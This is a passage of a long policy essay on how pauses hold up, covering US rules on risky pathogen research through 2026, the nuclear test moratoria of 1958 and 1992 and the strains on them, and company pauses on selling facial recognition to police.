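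By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have announced either the review body or the guidance for institutions. If it misses a deadline, the projects stay frozen. Unlike a company whose trial the FDA has put on hold, a virologist with a suspended grant cannot submit anything that officials must answer. Once the review body exists, it should review each proposal within 90 days where practicable. If departments and reviewers use all the time they are allowed, a project that stopped in mid-2025 could wait until April 2027.

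Meanwhile, institutions must set up their own review committees, train their researchers every year and certify every application. A researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work may lose federal funding for up to five years. NIH is also rewriting the biosafety guidelines that followed Asilomar. Its August 2026 draft, open for comment until 19 October, would extend them to all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research (NIH, 2026).

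The reactions were familiar. NIH welcomed the first explicit prohibition on such work in its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). ASM (2026) supported strong oversight but warned that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks. ASM's Allen Segal told CIDRAP News (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research.

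Lipsitch was not satisfied either, although his side of the argument had apparently won. He told Reardon (2026) in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out to be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how agencies carry it out.

### Why the argument kept returning

Each time officials changed the rules, they also changed which research the rules covered.

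| Measure | Research covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 researchers' pause | H5N1 made more transmissible in mammals | Voluntary halt |
| 2013 framework | H5N1, and later H7N9, able to spread through the air among mammals | Review against seven criteria |
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, SARS or MERS viruses made more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Halt, with exceptions for urgent work |
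| 2017 HHS procedure | Any pathogen enhanced until it is likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, except in vaccine and surveillance work | Review against eight criteria |
| 2024 policy | As in 2017, but including moderate disease and without the exceptions | Review; replaced before it took effect |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin made more dangerous, if the consequences could be significant | Suspension |
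| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, seven outcomes, if the consequences could be significant | Funding ban, with review of borderline work |

The phrase "gain-of-function" is part of the problem, because most of the changes it describes are harmless. The 2017 and 2024 policies avoided the term for that reason, but the 2025 order brought it back as "dangerous gain-of-function".

Any definition must also classify an experiment before anyone has done it. Some researchers objected to a test based on what they could "reasonably anticipate", because they would not need to do an experiment if they already knew its result. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent accidents has to rely on prediction, and that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have started. He is right, but a laboratory and its critics can still classify the same project differently in good faith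 when they have only predictions to go on.

The 2026 policy leaves at least as much room for judgment. It counts both a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity as "significant negative societal consequences." In a footnote, the government asks officials to weigh the research's possible contribution to medical products against these harms, even though it presents the policy as a flat prohibition.

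Every American measure has also been limited to research connected to federal funding, because the executive branch cannot regulate private laboratories without a statute. After the 2024 policy, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts had urged Congress to extend it to all such research, regardless of who funds it. Congress has not done so. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to report similar work funded by others. It can only encourage institutions that receive no such money to follow its rules, and it leaves broader controls to a working group.

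Epstein suggests using an existing American law that regulates possession of certain dangerous microbes and toxins, whoever pays for the research. The government could add enhanced pandemic pathogens to the list. The definition is again the obstacle, because a court might find it too vague for a laboratory to know what the law forbids, and vagueness matters more when the penalty is prosecution rather than a lost grant.

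The assessment that the Cambridge Working Group asked for in 2014 has not settled how large the risk is. That year Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on such flu viruses in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, which might kill millions of people or more. Fouchier replied in 2015 with an estimate implying that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby had started from accident rates across many laboratories, while Fouchier relied heavily on his own laboratory's precautions. More experiments on flu would not resolve that difference, but better records of laboratory accidents would narrow it.

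Benefits are no easier to estimate, because a finding may matter years later or never. But the case for stricter rules does not depend on precise numbers. When the possible harm is a pandemic, it is reasonable to ask for a specific benefit, which was the purpose of requiring that a virus be a plausible natural threat. The 2026 policy does not restore that requirement, which would have let officials separate research on a likely threat from research on an invented one without calculating either risk.

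The reviewers' place in government also invited suspicion. Under the 2013 and 2017 rules, review took place at HHS, above the funding agency, to reduce conflicts of interest. But HHS is NIH's parent department, and a project reached its reviewers only if researchers or NIH staff recognised that it met the rules' definition. In the Wuhan case, NIH decided its own grant needed no review.

The 2026 policy partly fixes this. A single body will serve the whole government, its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared their work outside the rules, a check that the 2017 system most obviously lacked. But the funding agencies will set the body up, and it can only make recommendations to them. A Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would instead create a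 separate board within the executive branch to review proposed federal funding for high-risk research.

### What the pauses may have cost

Researchers who opposed the pauses argue that the experiments help protect people from natural outbreaks. If health officials know which changes allow a bird virus to spread among mammals, they can look for those changes on farms and choose which strains to prepare vaccines against. The 2014 pause also stopped plainly defensive work. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, said it had interrupted his effort to develop a mouse for testing MERS treatments.

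The tuberculosis grants are the best evidence for this complaint. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so most research on it has little to do with a sudden pandemic. Some of the suspended projects concerned antibodies and had no direct link to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon that she thought the 2026 policy was meant to discourage all research connected with infectious disease. That intention is hard to confirm, but a university that could lose funding for five years has good reason to avoid any research close to what the policy restricts.

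The researchers' case is weaker for the bird flu experiments themselves. Critics such as Lipsitch have long doubted that health officials could use the findings in time, because monitoring of animal viruses is patchy and a genetic change that matters in one strain may not matter in another. They also argue that safer methods could answer many of the same questions. Nobody can point to a specific vaccine or warning that a paused project would have produced, so how much harm the pauses did remains largely a matter of judgement.

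Critics of weak oversight have a similar difficulty, since nobody has shown that an enhanced virus from a federally funded laboratory caused an outbreak. But they have strong evidence that the oversight system itself was weak. HHS reviewed fewer than one project a year, published little about its decisions and learned of projects mainly from the people who wanted to carry them out. A pause can fix such a system only if somebody later checks whether the new rules catch the projects they were meant to catch.

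Both complaints can be true, because oversight can miss most of the experiments that might start a pandemic while a suspension stops studies of a slow, treatable disease. Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, but other experts thought its wording was broad enough to restrict useful, low-risk studies. The government can still narrow the policy through the guidance it has yet to give institutions. Its decisions on the 40 suspended projects, especially the tuberculosis grants, will give the first evidence of whether it has.

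## Can a pause last when a rival may not keep it?

The American pauses on virus research could restrict only laboratories that depended on federal money. Governments that stop testing nuclear weapons have a harder problem, because they cannot cut off a rival's funding. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, and the Soviet Union ended that pause in September 1961. The United States stopped again in 1992 and has not resumed testing.

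### The experts' conference of 1958

The campaign against nuclear testing began with fallout from a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test, which contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Both superpowers came to see a use for a ban but disagreed about whether monitoring should come first. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet government at first wanted to stop testing before anyone set up monitoring, because it thought inspectors would spy. The American government wanted monitoring first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret.

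On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and the Americans were about to begin one, so President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. He proposed that scientists first work out whether anyone could detect a violation. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that a ban was a political matter, but in May he agreed to the meeting.

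The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August to establish which explosions a monitoring system could detect and what equipment it would need. Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect, since they give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion produces only seismic waves, and the experts had data from a single contained one, the American Rainier test of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of about 1,000 tonnes of TNT).

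Monitors also had to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outward in all directions, so the first movement at every distant station should be upward, while an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. This first movement is hard to read in a weak signal, so identifying smaller explosions takes more stations. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton. The Soviet delegation had proposed 100 to 110.

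William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, but few of those near one kiloton. The delegations accepted his suggestion but disagreed about who could order an inspection when the instruments left doubt. The Western side wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

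The day after the conference, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed. Any extension would depend on installing a control system and on progress in other arms control. All three governments then tested extensively in the two months before the talks began.

### The dispute over small explosions

The last American series before the pause included seven underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic data. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were considerably harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, then sent scientists to discuss it in November 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how the two delegations drew opposite conclusions from the same measurements.

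The Americans related an explosion's seismic magnitude, M, to its yield in kilotons, Y, by the formula M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the choice mattered mainly for small explosions. At one kiloton, the Soviet formula gives a magnitude about half a unit higher. Small earthquakes are so common that the Americans expected 25,000 a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists expected 3,000.

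American physicists also argued that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which they calculated might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. If so, a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton one. The Soviet scientists rejected the theory, and one suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

Barth finds that the scientists divided along national lines on nearly every point. But one of the Americans who defended the cavity theory was Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, so the objection was more than a pretext. The effect turned out to be real but smaller than the theory predicted. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 National Academies report that put the largest measured reduction at a factor of 70, in salt, and the likely reduction in hard rock at 20 to 40.

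Tactics also mattered to American officials, who weighed the publicity if the talks collapsed. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a discussion of the new data in which they heard that a break over monitoring would look far better than a break over the American demand for wider disarmament.

Richards and Zavales judge that the Americans were too pessimistic. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. They also point out that the governments had asked scientists to answer a political question. Scientists can measure how small an explosion their instruments detect, but someone else has to decide how much undetected testing a country can tolerate.

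### How the 1958 pause came apart

The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November 1958, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower announced that the United States was no longer bound but would hold off testing for the time being. In August 1959 he extended the American pause to the end of the year, and the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did. On 29 December he declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first, which left the American pause with no deadline and no condition for ending it.

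The negotiators came close to a partial agreement in early 1960, when the Americans proposed banning underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. The Soviet side accepted on condition that both sides also pause the smaller ones. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. France, which had not promised to pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet officials counted France as a Western power and cited its tests as grounds for resuming their own.

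On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. Within about two months it had conducted some 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons.

Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that testing would resume, and Andrei Sakharov, one of the leading designers, had objected in a note. A test series that size takes months to prepare, so the work was under way while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. During the pause, American scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 secret experiments in which the chain reaction released less energy than a few pounds of explosive. The public learned of them only in the 1980s. The US government also began a large research programme on detecting tests.

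But the United States was not ready to resume in full. That summer, a panel of scientists had advised President Kennedy that there was no urgent need to test. The first American explosion, small and underground, came two weeks after the Soviet one, and the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing pause openly, with huge explosions in the atmosphere, so better monitoring would not have saved it. Negotiators had spent nearly three years arguing about small explosions that a country might hide underground. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they and others carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

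### The law of 1992

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing in October 1991, and France did the same in April 1992. That August the US Senate voted 68 to 26 for a halt, against President George H. W. Bush's wishes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. The Independent reported that Bush signed the bill reluctantly and that it also stopped British tests, because Britain tested in Nevada.

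The law first stopped testing for nine months. For the next three and a quarter years, the government could carry out up to 15 tests, mainly to make warheads safer, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. After 30 September 1996, the law banned underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. If Congress did nothing, the temporary halt would become a lasting one, so supporters of testing had to persuade Congress to change the law.

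President Clinton never used the 15 tests. He extended the halt in July 1993 on condition that no other country tested, and kept it in place after China tested that October. He extended it again in 1994 and 1995. In 1996 senators proposed an amendment to loosen the ban. The administration warned in a letter printed in the Congressional Record that this could derail negotiations on a worldwide treaty, and the amendment failed. In September 1996 Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

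The exception for foreign tests turned out to be badly written. Under the original wording, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, a test by any foreign state would lift the prohibition. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, so the ban in American law ended less than two years after it took effect. Their tests gave the United States no reason to resume testing, and Clinton did not do so. The halt has been a matter of presidential choice ever since, although the United States has also signed the treaty.

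### Paying for a substitute

The main argument for continued testing was that a warhead's plutonium and explosives change over decades, so without tests nobody could be sure that an old design still worked. The government responded in 1993 by starting stockpile stewardship, a programme to learn about warheads without nuclear tests. Scientists take warheads apart each year to look for defects, simulate explosions on supercomputers and compare the results with data from more than 1,000 past American tests. They X-ray mock-ups during implosion and, in tunnels in Nevada, compress plutonium with chemical explosives in subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

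In earlier cases, the promised work was meant to make the activity safe enough to resume. Stockpile stewardship was instead meant to make nuclear testing unnecessary, and its failure would have been the reason to resume testing.

In 1995 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, worked with experienced weapon designers to study whether the country could maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. The group concluded in *Nuclear Testing* that the country could have high confidence in the safety, reliability and performance of the warheads it planned to keep. Very small tests would add little to that confidence. Tests with yields of about 500 tonnes of TNT would help more, but only if the government continued them indefinitely. JASON's conclusion depended on a strong programme of surveillance and research, so it did not support ending tests without funding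 that programme.

Clinton announced a week later that he would seek a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. He attached a set of safeguards, including funding for stewardship and readiness to resume testing. He would consider withdrawing from the treaty if his defence and energy secretaries could no longer certify a type of warhead critical to deterrence. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces report every year on whether they need a test, a duty Congress wrote into law in 2002, but no president has ordered one.

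The programme cost about $4.5 billion a year in the late 1990s. By 2024 the weapons budget had grown to about $19 billion, though only around $3 billion of that paid for research and experiments. Most of the rest went on security, refurbishing warheads and rebuilding factories.

The spending paid for laboratory studies, which JASON reviewed in 2006, that found the plutonium cores of most warheads should last at least a century. This removed one of the main technical worries. The National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, was meant to achieve fusion ignition by 2012 but did so only in December 2022.

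Some critics have long doubted that simulations can replace nuclear tests, and this doubt helped to defeat the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the US Senate in 1999. Others complain that the stockpile stewardship programme bought the weapons laboratories' support and improved their ability to design new weapons. The laboratories do judge their own case, since the directors who certify the warheads also receive the stewardship money. But many of their scientists had wanted to keep testing, and a director who found a serious fault would have good reason to report it. The laboratories must also report every year on whether tests are needed, which nobody had to do during the pause that began in 1958 once Eisenhower had let its deadline pass.

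### The moratorium under strain

France resumed nuclear testing in 1995 and ended it in January 1996, and China stopped that July. Since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and North Korea's last test was in 2017. By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories, but it could not take effect because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, had not done so.

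In November 2023, President Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to match the American position. Russia thus became one of the nine states that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the department does not test warheads, and that officials' later statements left unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. The energy secretary, whose department would carry out any warhead test, said that no nuclear explosions were planned. Putin ordered his officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations.

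In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. China called the charge groundless. CTBTO (2026), the body that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty, reported that its stations had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which the stations can reliably identify an explosion, and it could not determine their cause. The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

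American officials estimate the explosion's yield at about ten tonnes. According to the National Academies report that Liang cites, tests under 100 tonnes can help with safety and with simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton can help to improve more advanced designs. So a ten-tonne test, if it happened, would have taught China relatively little. The alleged plans for larger tests would matter more, especially as China has carried out only 45 known tests.

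The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. American officials now call it unverifiable, but the United States is one of the countries preventing those inspections by not ratifying it. The officials have a point that even an inspection might miss an explosion of a few tonnes. The strongest response is to let rivals visit each other's test sites without waiting for ratification. CNN reported in October that the American and Chinese governments had discussed reciprocal visits and that China had raised the idea (CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)). Chinese officials denied proposing the visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

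The United States is also trying to improve detection. On 30 September it set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to help scientists recognise small nuclear tests, according to the agency that runs its weapons laboratories (NNSA 2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive nuclear testing, but that he believed it was still exploring its options (*The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association 2026).

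On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). As of early December, the moratorium was holding, at least for explosions large enough for monitors to identify.

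### Why the later halt lasted

Detection made the later halt in nuclear testing easier to keep, because no government could run a programme of large tests in secret. The world's monitors caught all six North Korean tests. Monitoring removes the fear of being cheated, but a rival may still have reasons to leave a pause. The Soviet Union carried out its 1961 explosions even though everybody could detect them.

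The small number of countries also helped. Three governments could negotiate in 1958, and five had large arsenals in 1996. But France was outside the 1958 pause, and its four tests gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume testing.

The leading power's position probably mattered most. In 1958 Bethe's advisory panel told Eisenhower that continued testing by both sides would quickly erode the American lead. Interviewees in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) made nearly the same argument, warning that new American tests would prompt others to test and catch up. A halt suits a country that has already learned most of what testing can teach better than it suits a trailing rival. By 1958 the Soviet Union had carried out fewer than half as many tests as the United States.

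Stewardship explains why the Americans could stop testing, but not why Russia and China also stopped in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed and lost its main test site to newly independent Kazakhstan, while France and China each finished a series of tests before signing the treaty. A halt that began amid the hostility of 1961 might have failed even with the same American programme.

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987. The halt still brought some openness and goodwill, because during it American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, which no Soviet leader had allowed before.

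Clinton's decision to continue the US pause on nuclear testing while China and France tested went better. It gave the treaty talks time to finish and avoided setting an example of testing for other governments to follow. It worked partly because the Chinese and French tests did not threaten the American lead. A country that pauses alone cannot stop its rival from learning, and it loses more the further behind it starts. An AI supplier that holds back while competitors sell faces a similar risk.

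A country acting alone can limit the damage from a rival breaking the pause by staying ready to resume. The United States needed almost eight months to return to atmospheric testing after September 1961. It has since kept the ability to carry out a simple underground test within about six to ten months of an order, and a fully instrumented one within two to three years. That readiness makes waiting less risky, but a rival can see it as preparation to end the pause. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Trump's instruction to prepare for testing a direct threat to the moratorium.

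## What became of the pauses on selling facial recognition to police?

When several American technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to police between 2018 and 2020, many other suppliers kept selling it. Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for Congress to pass a law before ending their pauses, and Congress still has not passed one.

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and measures how similar two sets are. Verification compares one face with one record, as when a banking app checks a selfie against the customer's photo ID. Identification searches for one face among many records, or checks every face in a crowd against a watch list. Police mostly want identification, which gives the software many more chances to pick the wrong person. Microsoft warns customers that a match score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two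 faces belong to the same person, so someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match.

### Amazon and the FBI

Amazon announced its one-year pause on 10 June 2020, 16 days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. For two years, campaigners had been asking it to stop selling Rekognition to police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through the software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots (Fortune, 2020). Amazon disputed the test, arguing that the ACLU had set the cut-off for a match too low.

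There was little evidence for Amazon's statement that Congress appeared ready to regulate the technology. Democrats had introduced a police reform bill two days earlier. According to BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*, it included a provision to block live facial recognition on footage from federal officers' body cameras. Most American police work for cities and counties and mostly search still photographs, so the provision would have had little effect on the use that Amazon had paused. The House passed the bill that month and again in March 2021, but the Senate never did.

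When Amazon extended the pause in May 2021, a spokesperson declined to give more detail, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. The ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension but said the dangers had not changed in a year and governments should end police use of facial recognition, whichever company sold the software.

The scope of the pause came into dispute in January 2024. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the Justice Department's list of AI projects included Tyr, in which the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images. Neither the department nor Amazon would say whether the FBI could use the software's face features. Amazon replied that it had paused only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal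 investigations, and that it was false to suggest it had relaxed this pause.

In 2020 Amazon announced a much broader moratorium, on "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology", and said organisations that rescue trafficking victims and find missing children could continue to use it. The later wording limits the pause to one kind of agency, one feature and one purpose.

Amazon did not invent this wording to accommodate the FBI. For its article *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's service terms. The copy from 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium, while copies from 26 June onwards limited it to criminal investigations. The pause therefore had its narrower scope within 16 days of the announcement, which supports Amazon's denial that it had relaxed anything. But few people read service terms,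 and Amazon left the broader announcement on its website.

The current terms, dated 11 May 2026, are also hard to interpret. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, sets rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match that could affect a person's civil liberties, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the software. A separate clause bars "police departments" from using the same feature in criminal investigations. Either the rules will apply only once the moratorium ends, or some law enforcement agencies, most obviously the FBI, do not count as police departments. When Computer Weekly asked whether the pause covered federal agencies, Amazon replied without answering the question.

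The moratorium names only face comparison, which AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* list separately from face search, the feature that looks for a face in a stored collection. Read literally, the moratorium leaves out the kind of search that police want most. Amazon may well mean to cover both, and there is no public evidence that police have exploited the difference, but Amazon could remove the doubt by naming face search as well.

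Others have alleged plain breaches. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* described documents from a former employee's legal case in Britain alleging that British police had used Rekognition on millions of mugshots. The site had not verified the documents. Amazon denied the allegation, though its first response had centred on its moratorium not being a legal obligation. Outsiders can't inspect Amazon's sales records, so they have no good way to settle such a dispute.

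During the moratorium, Amazon staff also promoted other companies' products to police departments, including licence plate readers and a tool that tracks faces in video, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance*. This did not break the moratorium, which covered only Amazon's own software.

### Microsoft, IBM and Google

Microsoft made its pledge the day after Amazon. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (quoted in Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). This set a condition for ending the pause, whereas Amazon's pledge set a one-year limit. The pledge was also easy to adopt, because Microsoft was not selling the product to any police departments at the time, according to the Los Angeles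 Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

Nobody outside Microsoft could say which law would meet its condition. Microsoft's home state, Washington, had passed a law in March 2020 that let police use facial recognition with safeguards, such as a warrant for most continuous surveillance. A state senator who worked for Microsoft had sponsored it, and Smith praised it. The ACLU opposed it and wanted a moratorium. If Congress passed the same rules, Microsoft could reasonably say its condition had been met, even if the ACLU disagreed.

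Microsoft's original pledge covered "police departments in the United States", and Biometric Update's *Microsoft joins the crowd in declining to sell facial biometrics* noted at the time that this seemed to leave federal agencies as possible customers. Microsoft's April 2025 code of conduct makes the limit explicit by naming only state and local police departments. Its customer guidance also replaces the condition of a "national law" with "strong regulation, grounded in human rights", which could include state laws. The same guidance approves using identification to help officials prosecute a suspect already in custody. Because the ban covers only state and local police in the US, federal prosecutors and police abroad could still use it this way.

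But Microsoft also added restrictions it had never promised. Since June 2022 customers have had to register and get approval before using the identification features (Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022)). The code of conduct now forbids police anywhere in the world from running live facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings. In May 2024 Microsoft extended its ban on American police use to its service for building applications on OpenAI's models, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. These rules are easier to enforce than the pledge because customers who break them can lose access, but Microsoft can change them at any time.

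IBM was the first to withdraw, on 8 June 2020. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition software (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*). He named no condition for returning. In 2023, however, IBM won a contract worth about £54.7 million to develop a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, which would let police and immigration officers match photographs as well as fingerprints. IBM said this was consistent with its commitment because the platform was not a general-purpose product and would not be used for mass surveillance. That defence fits the wording of the 2020 letter, but many people who read the letter had understood IBM to be leaving the business.

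Google had held back before any of them. In December 2018 Kent Walker, its senior vice-president for global affairs, wrote that Google Cloud would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition service before "working through important technology and policy questions". This commitment was separate from the pledge on weapons that Google made earlier that year. Google did not list the questions or say who would decide that it had answered them. In 2019, after commissioning a human rights assessment, it released a tool that recognises celebrities, for approved media companies only. Its general image service detects faces but does not identify them. Google's restraint has lasted, and it seems to have cost the company little, since it was declining to launch a product and had no police customers to lose.

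### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and is the leading supplier of police body cameras, had the best-designed pause. In 2018 its chief executive, Rick Smith, said facial recognition was not accurate enough for officers to act on (Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*). That year the company set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in computing, law, policing and civil liberties.

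The board reported in June 2019. It concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and it set a minimum standard for returning to the question. The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* summarises the terms:

- The technology must perform "with far greater accuracy" and equally well across races, genders and other groups.
- If it does, the board would take up the question of whether facial recognition on body cameras could ever be ethical.
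- No police force should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process.
- Developers should have evidence that it brings benefits.

The first condition gave no figures, but laboratories could test for it, and error rates later fell. The design also separated the technical question from the moral one, so a good test result would reopen the discussion without deciding it. Axon accepted the recommendations, but its own statement was looser. Smith said the company would not be "commercializing" face matching on body cameras "at this time", and that its researchers would keep the board informed (*Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019)).

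The board broke up before it could judge the result. In June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a plan to put Taser-armed drones in schools. A majority of the board had recently voted against even a limited police trial of such drones. Nine members, most of the board, resigned within days. Axon halted the drone project and later set up a different advisory council. The resignations had nothing to do with facial recognition, but they removed the people who had set the conditions.

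On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first in the world to test Axon body cameras with facial recognition. Up to 50 officers wore them on ordinary shifts for the rest of the month. The software compared passers-by with a watch list of about 7,000 people, some wanted for serious crimes and others whom police had flagged as a safety risk. Officers received no alerts, and trained reviewers looked at possible matches afterwards. The force planned to assess the benefits after the test (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025).

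Axon published little evidence beforehand that the technology now met the board's conditions. The day before the trial began, its chief executive wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) that the company had paused because the technology was not ready for responsible use, and that it was now resuming its evaluation. Axon did not release test results for body cameras or figures for different racial groups, and it did not name the supplier of the matching software. In a statement to the Associated Press, it acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle still affected accuracy and could affect it more for people with darker skin, which was one of the board's two main objections in 2019.

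In an AP report carried by Sentinel Colorado, Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the ethics board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Axon called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. This fits the wording of its 2019 statement, since it was not yet selling the feature, but conflicts with the board's recommendation that Axon not develop face matching products at all.

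Axon has a fair argument for running a trial. Laboratory tests use still photographs, so the only way to learn how well the software works with a moving camera at night is to try it on one. Fracking and pig organs raised the same circular problem, in which evidence needed to end a pause could come only from using the technology. Axon also withheld the alerts from officers, so none of them could stop somebody because of a false match. But it could have published its laboratory results first, named its supplier, and asked its advisers to confirm in public that the 2019 conditions were met or to explain why they no longer applied.

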